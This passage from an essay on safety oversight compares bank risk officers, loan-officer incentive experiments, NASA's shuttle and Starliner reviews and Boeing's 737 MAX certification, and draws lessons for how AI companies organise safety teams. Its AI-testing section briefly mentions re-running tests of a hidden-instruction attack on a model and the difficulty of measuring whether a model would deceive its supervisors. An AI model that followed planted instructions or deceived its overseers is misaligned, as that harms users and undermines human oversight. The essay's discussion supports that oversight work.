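The officers also scored each applicant's credit risk. These scores did not affect their pay, and the researchers told the officers that nobody running the sessions would review the scores. Officers on the volume bonus still rated the same applicants as safer. The inflation was up to 0.3 standard deviations in the paper's introduction, but up to 0.16 in its detailed results. Cole and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had looked less hard for bad signs, wanted their scores to match their approvals, or talked themselves into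 believing that the loans were sound.

This matters for the dispute between the economists and Vaughan because an incentive may change the recorded risk as well as the decision, and perhaps what people sincerely believe. A bank that looked only at the scores its officers gave could then mistake a worse set of loans for a safer one.

Two popular remedies, deferred pay and personal liability, did less than one might hope. When the researchers delayed the rewards by three months, the penalty scheme no longer made officers open more sections. When they gave officers 200 rupees at the start that they could lose through bad decisions, the officers became only slightly more careful, and the difference was not statistically significant. Real bankers can also lose their jobs, so the second result probably understates the effect of personal liability.

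Differences between officers were larger than the effect of pay. Under the baseline scheme, an officer at the 75th percentile for effort read 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while moving to the penalty scheme raised reading by 23%. A company's choice of who checks its products may therefore matter as much as how it pays them.

These officers were deciding on old loans in a laboratory, for about one and a half times their hourly wage. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a change in real jobs. In 2005, a large American bank asked about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division to seek out new customers. It cut their salaries by 20% and added a bonus, with half based on the value of their loans, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they made decisions.

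The bank applied the scheme to officers whose records were in one of two personnel computer systems left over from a merger, rather than choosing officers at random. The two groups had handled similar applications and made similar loans the year before, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. But the bank changed the officers' duties along with their pay, so the bonus may not explain the whole effect.

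The officers on the new scheme made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. They didn't attract more or better applications, but they approved more of those they had and often lent more than the customer had asked for. Defaults rose by 24%.

As a quality check, the bank barred officers from joining the bonus scheme if reviewers found unsatisfactory work in more than 5% of their approvals. But the additional loans looked acceptable, with credit scores and interest rates much like those of other loans. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers gave more weight to the credit scores and overlooked unfavorable information that the scores did not capture, such as what they had learned about a customer's business in an interview. Unlike in the Indian experiment, the officers' own average risk ratings did not change, but those ratings had much less influence on approvals.

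A launch team could pass a safety checklist in much the same way. The system might pass every required test, while a tester's unease about some odd behavior doesn't affect the decision because no item on the checklist covers it.

The bank's separate risk-management division had access to the results and enough influence to get the scheme stopped. It monitored the pilot every month, and in early 2006 it told management that defaults were higher than expected and recommended going back to fixed salaries. Management agreed, but by then the bank had made a year's worth of riskier loans.

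### Testing AI models

The most transferable finding is probably that the same professionals report and decide differently when their pay and supervision change. The audit firms in Gujarat did so while working under both systems at once, and the American loan officers did so from one year to the next. It would be surprising if engineers did not respond to such changes too. The sizes of the effects may not transfer, since an engineer's salary, shares and reputation differ greatly from a few hundred rupees for an afternoon's work.

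Repeating a random sample of tests should also work for some AI faults. Suppose the product team reports that the hidden-instruction trick succeeded 5 times in 1,000 attempts, and a second team repeats the test on the same version and finds that it succeeded 20 times. Chance would seldom produce so large a gap, so someone should find out what caused it. The company could also reward testers whose results match the repeat tests, as the fund in Gujarat did.

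But pollution and bad loans have agreed measures. Two engineers can sample the same chimney, and a lender can see whether a borrower has repaid. It is much harder to estimate how likely a model is to deceive its supervisors in an untested situation, or how much it would help someone build a weapon. Competent testers may disagree about which test to use, and there may be no true figure to compare their answers with. A bonus for agreeing with a second team could then reward both teams for missing the same problem. For such hazards, a recheck can show whether the testers ran the tests they described and reported all the results, but not whether those tests measured the hazard well.

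A bank can also detect the effects of a bad incentive sooner than an AI company can, because it makes many loans and bad ones tend to default quickly. In the Indian loan data, more than 90% of defaults came within five months. The American bank's risk managers had thousands of loans, so they could notice when the default rate rose from about 4% to 5%. At either rate, a company that releases ten models a year would expect a serious failure about once every two years. If it doubled its bonuses for fast launches, it could need decades of accident records to tell whether that had been a mistake.

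## Statistical studies of banks and manufacturers

Researchers have far more data on banks than on AI companies. The United States has hundreds of listed banks with similar businesses. Many name a chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who oversees risk across the whole company, and some publish that person's pay. Banks' mistakes show up in loan defaults, quarterly accounts and daily share prices, so researchers don't have to wait for a rare disaster to study them.

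A bank's chief risk officer mainly protects the bank's own money, while an AI safety team is also supposed to protect people outside the company. But both have to challenge colleagues who may earn more by taking risks.

### Strong and weak risk departments

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 of the 100 largest US bank holding companies, which own banks and often other financial businesses. They chose these companies partly because they typically consist of several subsidiaries, each with its own managers and board, so someone has to watch the risks of the whole group. A conglomerate that builds AI also needs someone to watch risks across its subsidiaries.

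They used annual reports and other filings to score each company's risk department for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combines six items:

- whether the company has a CRO or someone with an equivalent job
- whether the CRO is an executive officer
- whether the CRO is among the five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay, without shares and options, compares with the chief executive's total pay
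- whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average that year

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, set the weights by finding the combination of the six items that captures the most variation between companies. An item therefore gets a large weight because it tends to vary with the others, not because it does more to reduce risk. In 2005 and 2006, JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 on average and Citigroup 0.48.

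The score measures the CRO's rank and the board's attention. It leaves out whom the CRO reports to, who sets the risk department's budget, and what its staff earn bonuses for.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or roughly 13 days. The typical fall was 4.7%. If a company's score was one standard deviation higher, about 40% of the gap between JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, its losses on such days the next year were 5.4% smaller. That would turn a 4.7% fall into one of about 4.4%. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2%, which would make the fall about 4.1%.

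Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller losses on the worst days in 2007 and 2008. The reason is less clear. At first they seemed to have held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but this difference largely disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more carefully for company size.

Risk may also affect the score, because a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a powerful CRO to manage them. Alternatively, a cautious chief executive may both avoid risk and listen to the CRO, which would make CROs look more useful than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli found more support for this second possibility. Banks whose shares fell most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk departments more than other banks did, and they had weaker ones over the next decade. Dey and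 Smith (2016), in *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk*, found lower scores at banks with materialistic chief executives, which also suggests that the chief executive may influence both the risk department and the risks.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem by predicting each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk departments between 1998 and 2000. One bank's taste for risk should have little effect on what its peers did. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower risk, although banks of similar size may have other things in common, such as closer attention from regulators.

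The result from comparing each bank with itself is fragile. In an appendix, Ellul and Yerramilli kept the weights fixed instead of recalculating them every year, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they added a seventh item, whether the managers' main risk committee reported to the board instead of the chief executive. In both cases the estimate still pointed toward lower risk, and the results from comparing different banks still held.

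### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom the chief risk officer (CRO) reports to. They recorded how 372 US banks were organized in 2006 and compared their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank lost 38%. Returns were significantly higher at banks whose CRO reported directly to the board than at other banks, and significantly lower at those whose CRO reported to the chief executive. Having the CRO on the executive board, the top group of managers, made no significant difference.

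This is the most direct evidence on reporting lines, but it comes from very few banks. Aebi and colleagues knew the reporting lines of only 85 banks, most of them relatively large. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. Returns across the full sample had a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points, so two groups of six or seven banks picked at random could easily have average returns 20 points apart. Aebi and colleagues adjusted for size, capital and other differences, which removes some of this noise, but a few unusual banks could still have produced the result.

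The banks chose their reporting lines before the crisis began, so the crisis cannot have caused them. But a board that already worried about risk may have been more likely to have the CRO report to it directly, and its bank might have done better anyway. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good way to rule this out.

Having the chief risk officer report directly to the board should help only if the board wants less risk. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximize shareholders' wealth, which led the banks to take risks that turned out badly. Such a board might have been no more receptive than the chief executive to a risk officer's warning in 2006.

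The evidence about cybersecurity is weaker still, though a security chief's job is much like an AI safety head's. CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026) describes a survey in which 64% of chief information security officers reported to the technology department and 11% to the chief executive. The consultancy Forrester asked people in charge of security how many breaches their companies had suffered. In its *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs*, 19% of those aligned with the chief executive estimated three to five breaches, compared with 29% of those aligned with the technology department and 27% of those aligned with a risk department.

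Forrester treats this as a reason to move security chiefs under the chief executive. But the figures are respondents' own estimates, and companies that take security seriously may be more likely to give the security chief a senior boss. The figures also cover only one range, so they don't show how many companies had six or more breaches. Basic facts in such surveys can also be unreliable. The software company Splunk first reported that 82% of security chiefs report directly to the chief executive. It later corrected *The path to digital resilience starts with your board* (2025) to say only that 82% "interact directly" with the chief executive.

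### A law that required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, forced some banks to change their structure. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a separate risk committee of the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and that committee.

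*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used this law to study 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. It first compared banks that had to change with banks that already had the required committee or officer, then compared banks above each size threshold with smaller ones that the law did not cover. Neither comparison showed that a risk committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk. The first found weak evidence that chief risk officers increased it.

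Risk fell after the law passed, but the comparison with other banks suggests that something else caused the drop, perhaps other parts of the law or the end of the crisis.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that banks may have treated the new chief risk officer (CRO) posts as a nuisance, or appointed people not qualified to catch serious problems. They also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a CRO. Pernell and colleagues attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks afterwards. An AI company could have the same problem if it appoints a head of safety and its product teams then assume that safety is someone else's job.

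Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no effect among 94 banks, but a moderate effect is still possible, especially since their data end in 2015, the year of the final deadline. Their finding also doesn't contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how powerful the risk department was. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had a chief risk officer (CRO), and could not tell from the filings whether the CRO reported to the people specified in the law.

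Other work on strength gives some support to Ellul and Yerramilli. Baugh, Ege and Yust, in *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, found that banks that disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls later took more risk and performed worse. Degl'Innocenti and Zhou (2023), in *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd Frank Act*, found that complex bank holding companies affected by the Dodd-Frank Act made riskier loans afterwards. They suggest that these companies' risk departments may have become weaker and less independent, despite the new requirements.

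### A second opinion on mortgages

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), which analyzed 75,000 mortgage applications that one large German bank received between 2008 and 2011. Berg observed in a 2014 working paper that most banks seem to deliberately give loan officers incentives to lend more and risk managers incentives to limit risk. The risk managers at the German bank earned a salary.

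A loan needed a risk manager's approval only if the recorded facts about the application put it on the risky side of a sharp threshold. Suppose the bank scored applications from 0 to 100 and required a review below 60. An applicant who scored 59 would be almost identical to one who scored 61, but only the first would face a review. If the review had no effect, borrowers who scored 59 should default about as often as those who scored 61, or slightly more often. If 2% of the borrowers at 61 defaulted and only 0.9% of those at 59, the review would be the most likely explanation. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

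The bank also moved its threshold during the period, which gave Berg a second test. If it raised the threshold from 60 to 65, for example, applicants who scored 62 would now need a review, while those who scored 70 still would not. Berg could compare how defaults changed in two such groups, which cancels out anything that affected both equally, such as a stronger economy. He concluded that the risk managers' involvement cut the default rate by more than half.

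In conference slides, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, whose job in the Catholic Church was to argue against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate knew no more than the candidate's supporters but had different incentives. He rarely stopped a candidate, because the supporters knew he would be there and proposed better ones. Landier and colleagues' model predicts the same effect for traders who need a risk manager's approval. This is another reason not to judge a safety team by its number of vetoes.

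DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what explained them. With any such threshold, loan officers may adjust the facts on a weak application to avoid a review. The worst loans would then fall just outside the range that gets reviewed, making the reviews look more effective than they were. Default data also leave out good borrowers whom the reviewers turned away. And since Berg compared reviewed loans with unreviewed ones, his results don't show whether the same risk managers would have done worse if they had reported to the head of lending.

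An AI company could copy this design. It has too few major launches to compare, but it may make thousands of smaller changes a year, such as giving an assistant access to another tool. If it sent every change above a certain risk score to a separate reviewer, it could compare later faults in changes just above and just below the cutoff. It would need to set the score by a fixed rule so that product teams could not choose which side their changes fell on.

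### Stock options and product recalls

Researchers have also studied how the targets of a company's top managers affect physical safety. One target is the share price, which matters a lot to a chief executive who owns stock options. An option lets her buy shares later at a price set now. If the share price rises from $100 to $150, an option to buy at $100 is worth $50. If the price falls, she doesn't use the option, and she loses no more at $50 than at $90.

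*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes research by Wowak, Mannor and Wowak at the University of Notre Dame, and explains that boards grant stock options partly because they expect chief executives to be too cautious. The researchers looked at companies in two industries that the Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. They compared each company's product recalls with the share of its chief executive's pay that came from options, averaged over two years.

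Companies that paid more in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls. According to an estimate quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. If that is a relative increase, a 10% chance of a recall would rise to 13.5%.

The options were not assigned at random. A board may grant more of them when it wants the company to try new products, and new products may lead to more recalls under any pay scheme. A recall is also an imperfect sign of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that another would leave on the shelves. The link between options and recalls was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, according to NC State's summary of the research, so the same pay scheme may affect some leaders much more than others.

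Studies of banks do not show the same pattern. Ellul and Yerramilli found no relationship between a bank's tail risk, which measures losses on the worst days, and how strongly its chief executive's pay depended on the share price or its swings. Aebi and colleagues cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that bank chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and lost huge sums themselves. That fits Vaughan's picture of people who sincerely underestimate a risk better than the picture of managers who knowingly gamble with other people's money. But Aebi and colleagues also cite Bebchuk and colleagues, who found that top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had cashed out large amounts of pay before their banks collapsed.

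### Earnings forecasts and injuries at work

Financial analysts also set a target for listed companies by forecasting their earnings, and investors can react harshly to a small miss. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% after its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent below the forecast.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether employees get hurt more often when managers are trying to avoid missing an earnings forecast. Caskey and Ozel couldn't observe this pressure directly, so they looked for companies that had met the forecast or just beaten it. Some of these companies would have done so by luck, but others probably found ways to raise their profit slightly. The sample had 35,350 yearly injury records from individual workplaces of 868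 companies between 2002 and 2011 (Metroforensics, 2017). It excluded banks and regulated industries.

About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to the trade publication OHS Insider. In a factory with 1,000 workers, that is about 42 injuries a year instead of 37. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated the gap at 5% to 15%.

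This result is more convincing because the comparison group includes companies that missed their forecasts as well as those that beat them comfortably. If injuries simply rose when business was bad, the companies that missed should have had the most. Caskey and Ozel also found that companies that just met forecasts had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce without stopping production. These changes might explain the extra injuries. A manager can cancel some training and ask for extra shifts without ordering unsafe work or thinking of either step as a decision about safety.

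The study can't show what the same factories would have done without a forecast to meet. Something else may both push a company just above its forecast and raise injuries, such as a surge in orders that keeps everyone working late.

Attention from analysts may also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. These companies were more likely to put safety clauses in the chief executive's contract, and their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. This finding is compatible with the earlier one, since a company may become safer when more outsiders watch it and still cut corners in a year when it is about to miss its forecast by a cent.

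This suggests that the risk of a rushed launch by an AI unit inside a listed conglomerate may depend on the parent's finances as well as the unit's own targets. A safety head could ask for extra test results when a launch falls just before the end of a quarter in which the parent is close to its forecast.

### Which part of placement has the best support

The statistical evidence is strongest for the effect of performance metrics. Caskey and Ozel's result covers hundreds of companies and agrees with the loan-officer experiments, in which the researchers set the pay themselves. Berg also credits incentives in his study, where he thinks the risk managers helped because their goals differed from the loan officers'. The main contrary result is the lack of a link between chief executives' pay and risk at banks. This may mean that targets have more effect on people who make many small decisions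 than on someone who makes a few large ones.

The case for changing the reporting line is much weaker. Aebi and colleagues' result favors reporting to the board over reporting to the chief executive, but it depends on 13 banks, and the experiments with internal auditors give some reason to expect people to be less frank with a board. The Dodd-Frank results suggest that a company gains little from giving someone a new title and a prescribed boss if that person has no real influence.

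None of these studies isolates the effect of who controls a safety team's budget. Caskey and Ozel's finding on spending cuts comes closest, but the cuts were to discretionary spending in general and may not have affected the safety staff. Annual reports often name the CRO and sometimes give the CRO's pay, but researchers would need to know who sets the risk department's budget and how often that person cuts it. Until companies publish those details, the lack of statistics is a poor reason to think budgets matter less than targets.

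## Aerospace: inquiries at NASA and Boeing

Accident inquiries often show what happened to a particular warning, because investigators can collect the memos and question the people who were in the meeting. The bank studies rarely show this. NASA and Boeing are especially useful cases because both reorganized their safety work after a disaster, and investigators later examined how the new arrangement performed.

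### Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected freezing weather, and the engineers feared that rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and let hot gas escape. They did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's booster managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's staff left the call to discuss it. During the break, a senior executive told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

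The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the argument. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call either. The engineers reported the danger in time, but they had no authority to stop the launch, and their warning reached only the managers who wanted to go ahead.

### Safety staff paid by the programs they checked

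The Rogers Commission wanted a head of safety who reported directly to NASA's administrator, had direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, and was independent of its programs. NASA opened a headquarters safety office within six months. After the loss of a second shuttle, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that the new head of safety lacked this direct authority and that safety staff across the agency still depended on NASA's programs and field centers for money.

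This dependence went back to the early 1960s, when the human spaceflight program paid for a short-lived reliability office. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programs they oversaw. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the field centers' safety offices still got most of their funds this way. It also suggested that most NASA safety managers thought central funding would make them independent, but NASA had not introduced it by 2003.

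A safety manager who wanted to study a shuttle hazard might have needed money from the people whose schedule the study could disrupt. The Columbia board found that the program was deciding for itself how much safety and engineering oversight it needed. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick. NASA had eliminated safety jobs and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Safety careers had also lost prestige, which gave ambitious engineers a reason to work elsewhere.

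In January 2003, a piece of foam came loose during Columbia's launch and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, an example of what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. Engineers on a Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but program managers saw no need for them. The foam had made a hole in the wing, and Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its crew of seven.

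Funding was only part of the problem. The board thought communication was poor mainly because the assessment team had little direct connection to the mission managers. Safety staff also did not speak up. Independent funding might have made them more willing to do so, but the inquiry's findings cannot establish this, because the staff may have shared the managers' view of the foam.

### A technical authority for the shuttle

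The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended creating a technical authority, a group of engineers responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. According to Spaceflight Now, only this group would grant waivers from technical standards, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the program's costs. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff. It wanted NASA to prepare a detailed plan for these changes before flying the shuttle again.

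The technical authority would have controlled waivers as well as checking the program's work. Suppose a standard says that a seal must not fly below 53°F, and the forecast is 36°F. A program manager who controls waivers can weigh the cold against the delay and decide to launch, and a conventional safety office might only be able to object. With a separate technical authority, he needs permission from an engineer who loses nothing by waiting.

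The board's main model was the US Navy. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, keeps technical and funding authority over safety matters away from program managers. Its director serves for at least eight years. If nobody offers a minority opinion, its managers must critically examine the decision themselves. By 2003 the nuclear Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a research center that independently checks Air Force launches. These launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

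This evidence is weaker than it looks because the board chose organizations it already knew were successful, and did not report how many others had a similar structure and a worse record. Differences in the rockets, budgets and payloads may also explain some of the gap in launch failures.

In 2003 NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers could investigate problems in any program. It then gave its chief engineer an independent technical authority, with named specialists who set standards and approved waivers in their own fields. This was fairly close to what the board had wanted, but Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, moved the technical authority into the field centers' engineering departments. NASA wrote the new arrangement into its program management rules in 2007.

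NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine, all funded independently of the program. If one of them disagrees with a program manager, the dispute can go up both chains of command, as far as the administrator. However, the manager may proceed "at risk" before the dispute is resolved, as long as the next level up knows, so the technical authority does not have an unconditional power to stop work.

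The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but that is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing another 22 flights safely even if nothing had improved.

### Starliner and the technical authority

Boeing's Starliner capsule was a more revealing test of NASA's arrangement. Boeing developed it under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. During its first crewed flight, in June 2024, five thrusters failed on the approach to the station. The crew and controllers recovered four of them, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the two astronauts should return in it. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

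The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) strongly praised this decision. The panel, a group of outside advisers, thought that the technical authority's experts "had an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that the capsule was safe instead of making doubters prove it unsafe.

NASA's own investigation team interviewed 66 people. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some of them felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, the reverse of what the panel had praised. Technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data, and one person said arguing the opposing side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reproduces the finding that the leaders of NASA's crew program and of Boeing seemed to dismiss dissent. NASA teams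 outside the program felt excluded from critical decisions, while people inside it felt overwhelmed by outside advice.

Both accounts may be partly right. The investigators agreed that the mission was "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety" (Michigan Public, 2026), and miserable meetings can still end in a good decision. But the panel has been too optimistic before. In 1996 it approved NASA's plan to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor, and three years later another review found that the shuttle's safety organization was not independent enough.

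The investigation identified three root causes: NASA had been too hands-off with its contractor, Boeing had done inadequate systems engineering, and the crew program had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful providers. NASA admitted that its wish for a second provider had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The investigation did not settle whether the technical authority works.

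Decisions made before the launch give more reason for doubt. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, yet NASA accepted the risk of further trouble without resolving whether they could get hotter than the temperatures covered in testing. The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel also could not determine how a requirement for backup thrusters in the crew module came to be waived, apparently without suitable test data. The Columbia board had wanted a technical authority to control this kind of waiver. When Starliner returned without its crew, one of the crew module's thrusters failed, leaving a single backup for that direction of movement. According to the investigators, losing that backup as well would have killed a crew.

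Technical authority also did not change the program managers' incentives. Witnesses commonly believed that these managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Engineers with separate funding can refuse a waiver in such an organization, but they have to argue with people whose careers depend on getting it.

It was also unclear who should decide. NASA did not declare a mishap while Starliner was in orbit. Declaring one would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Instead, the program, the space station managers and Boeing had overlapping roles. Even with a more senior boss and a larger budget, NASA's safety office could still have had no clear part in this decision.

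In its next annual report, the panel said a strong technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained support from leaders (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, 2026). No astronauts will fly on Starliner until 2028, according to Fortune (*NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission*, 2026).

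### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

Boeing's engineers then reported mainly to the leaders of its business units and aircraft programs, who were responsible for costs and deadlines, and secondarily to the chief engineer. An engineer who thought a design needed more work usually had to persuade a manager who would be held accountable for the delay.

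The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets some Boeing employees approve some designs and witness some tests on its behalf. Boeing had over 1,000 people in the unit that does this, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The law requires them to act independently of Boeing when they do the FAA's work, but Boeing pays them. They had much the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat, but they also depended on the company for promotion.

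In 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for the MAX, it surveyed the employees whom the FAA relied on for certification work. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show how often the pressure changed a decision, but many of these employees evidently did not feel independent.

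The expert panel also reported that specialists in human factors, who study how people use equipment, worked closely with Boeing's engineers and pilots in Seattle when the company developed the 757 and 767. They later lost influence as Boeing reorganized, decentralized, downsized and moved its headquarters. Faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond played a major part in the MAX crashes. These specialists might have challenged those assumptions if they had still been closer to the design work, although the panel did not investigate that.

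### How Boeing avoided simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without practicing in a flight simulator. Simulator sessions are expensive for airlines, so avoiding them was a selling point. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure followed the decision over several years.

In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each MAX if its pilots needed simulator training to switch. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone. Boeing made avoiding simulator training one of the MAX program's design objectives.

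In 2013 Boeing employees thought that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and more training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed.

In 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, before the FAA had decided whether they would. In March 2016 the chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Around the same time, Boeing's engineers were extending MCAS to work at lower speeds, which made it more dangerous if it misfired. Later that year the FAA accepted computer training instead of a simulator course.

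The chief technical pilot continued to defend the decision, writing in 2017 that Boeing would not allow a simulator requirement and would confront any regulator who tried to impose one. Boeing also discouraged airlines from asking for simulator training. In January 2020, after both crashes, the company recommended it for all MAX pilots.

By the time engineers and regulators considered how much pilots needed to know, the sales contract meant that one of the answers would cost Boeing money. This is better evidence about performance metrics than about reporting lines. Engineers who reported to the chief engineer would still have worked for a company that stood to lose $150 million, and the employee who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan despite being formally independent.

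The story also doesn't explain the crashes by itself. Pilots who knew about MCAS might have responded better, but Boeing had also designed it to rely on a single sensor. The committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and very weak FAA oversight. Its Democratic staff alone wrote the report, though they had access to an estimated 600,000 pages of records. In 2022 a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud, so treating his messages as proof of a crime would be rash.

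### The 2019 reorganization

After the second crash, a committee of Boeing's board reviewed how the company designed aircraft. On its advice, Boeing announced in 2019 that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reported directly to the chief executive. Boeing also created a Product and Services Safety organization, whose leader reported to both the chief engineer and a new Aerospace Safety Committee of the board. The leader Boeing chose had previously been in charge of safety in Boeing's commercial aircraft business and of the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.

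In 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. It also separated the administration of the staff who acted for the FAA from design engineers and business units. A year later it gave these staff an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser for problems at work.

Congress had the FAA assemble an expert panel to check whether such measures worked. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It found that the restructuring had made it harder for managers to interfere with the staff acting for the FAA or to retaliate against them. However, ordinary company managers could still influence these employees' salaries and their ranking for temporary layoffs. Some of these employees said that after they raised concerns about interference, their bosses treated them differently and their assignments changed without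 their asking.

Some of the engineers in this unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors. They still reported to the old ones, despite the change "on paper", and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. This finding covers only the engineers who acted for the FAA, not the company's other engineers.

The panel found similar problems with Speak Up, a reporting system that Boeing launched in 2019. Many employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, which put them back in the arrangement that the reform was meant to replace. The panel could not confirm that anyone then recorded and resolved these reports systematically. Managers could also end up investigating complaints from employees in their own reporting line, whose pay they controlled.

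Boeing had also tied executives' bonuses to safety, but only weakly. For 2022 the company scored its performance at 116% of target, and product safety contributed 5 of those 116 percentage points. To qualify for long-term awards, executives had to complete safety training, which is much easier than making an aircraft safer. A 2020 rule could have had more effect because it let the board take back bonuses from executives who broke safety rules or were negligent in supervising someone who did.

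The panel's evidence has limits. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them cautious. More importantly, the panel asked Boeing for measures of whether the new protections for staff acting for the FAA were working, and Boeing supplied none. The panel could see that Boeing had changed its structure but could not tell how many safety decisions had changed as a result.

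### The door plug

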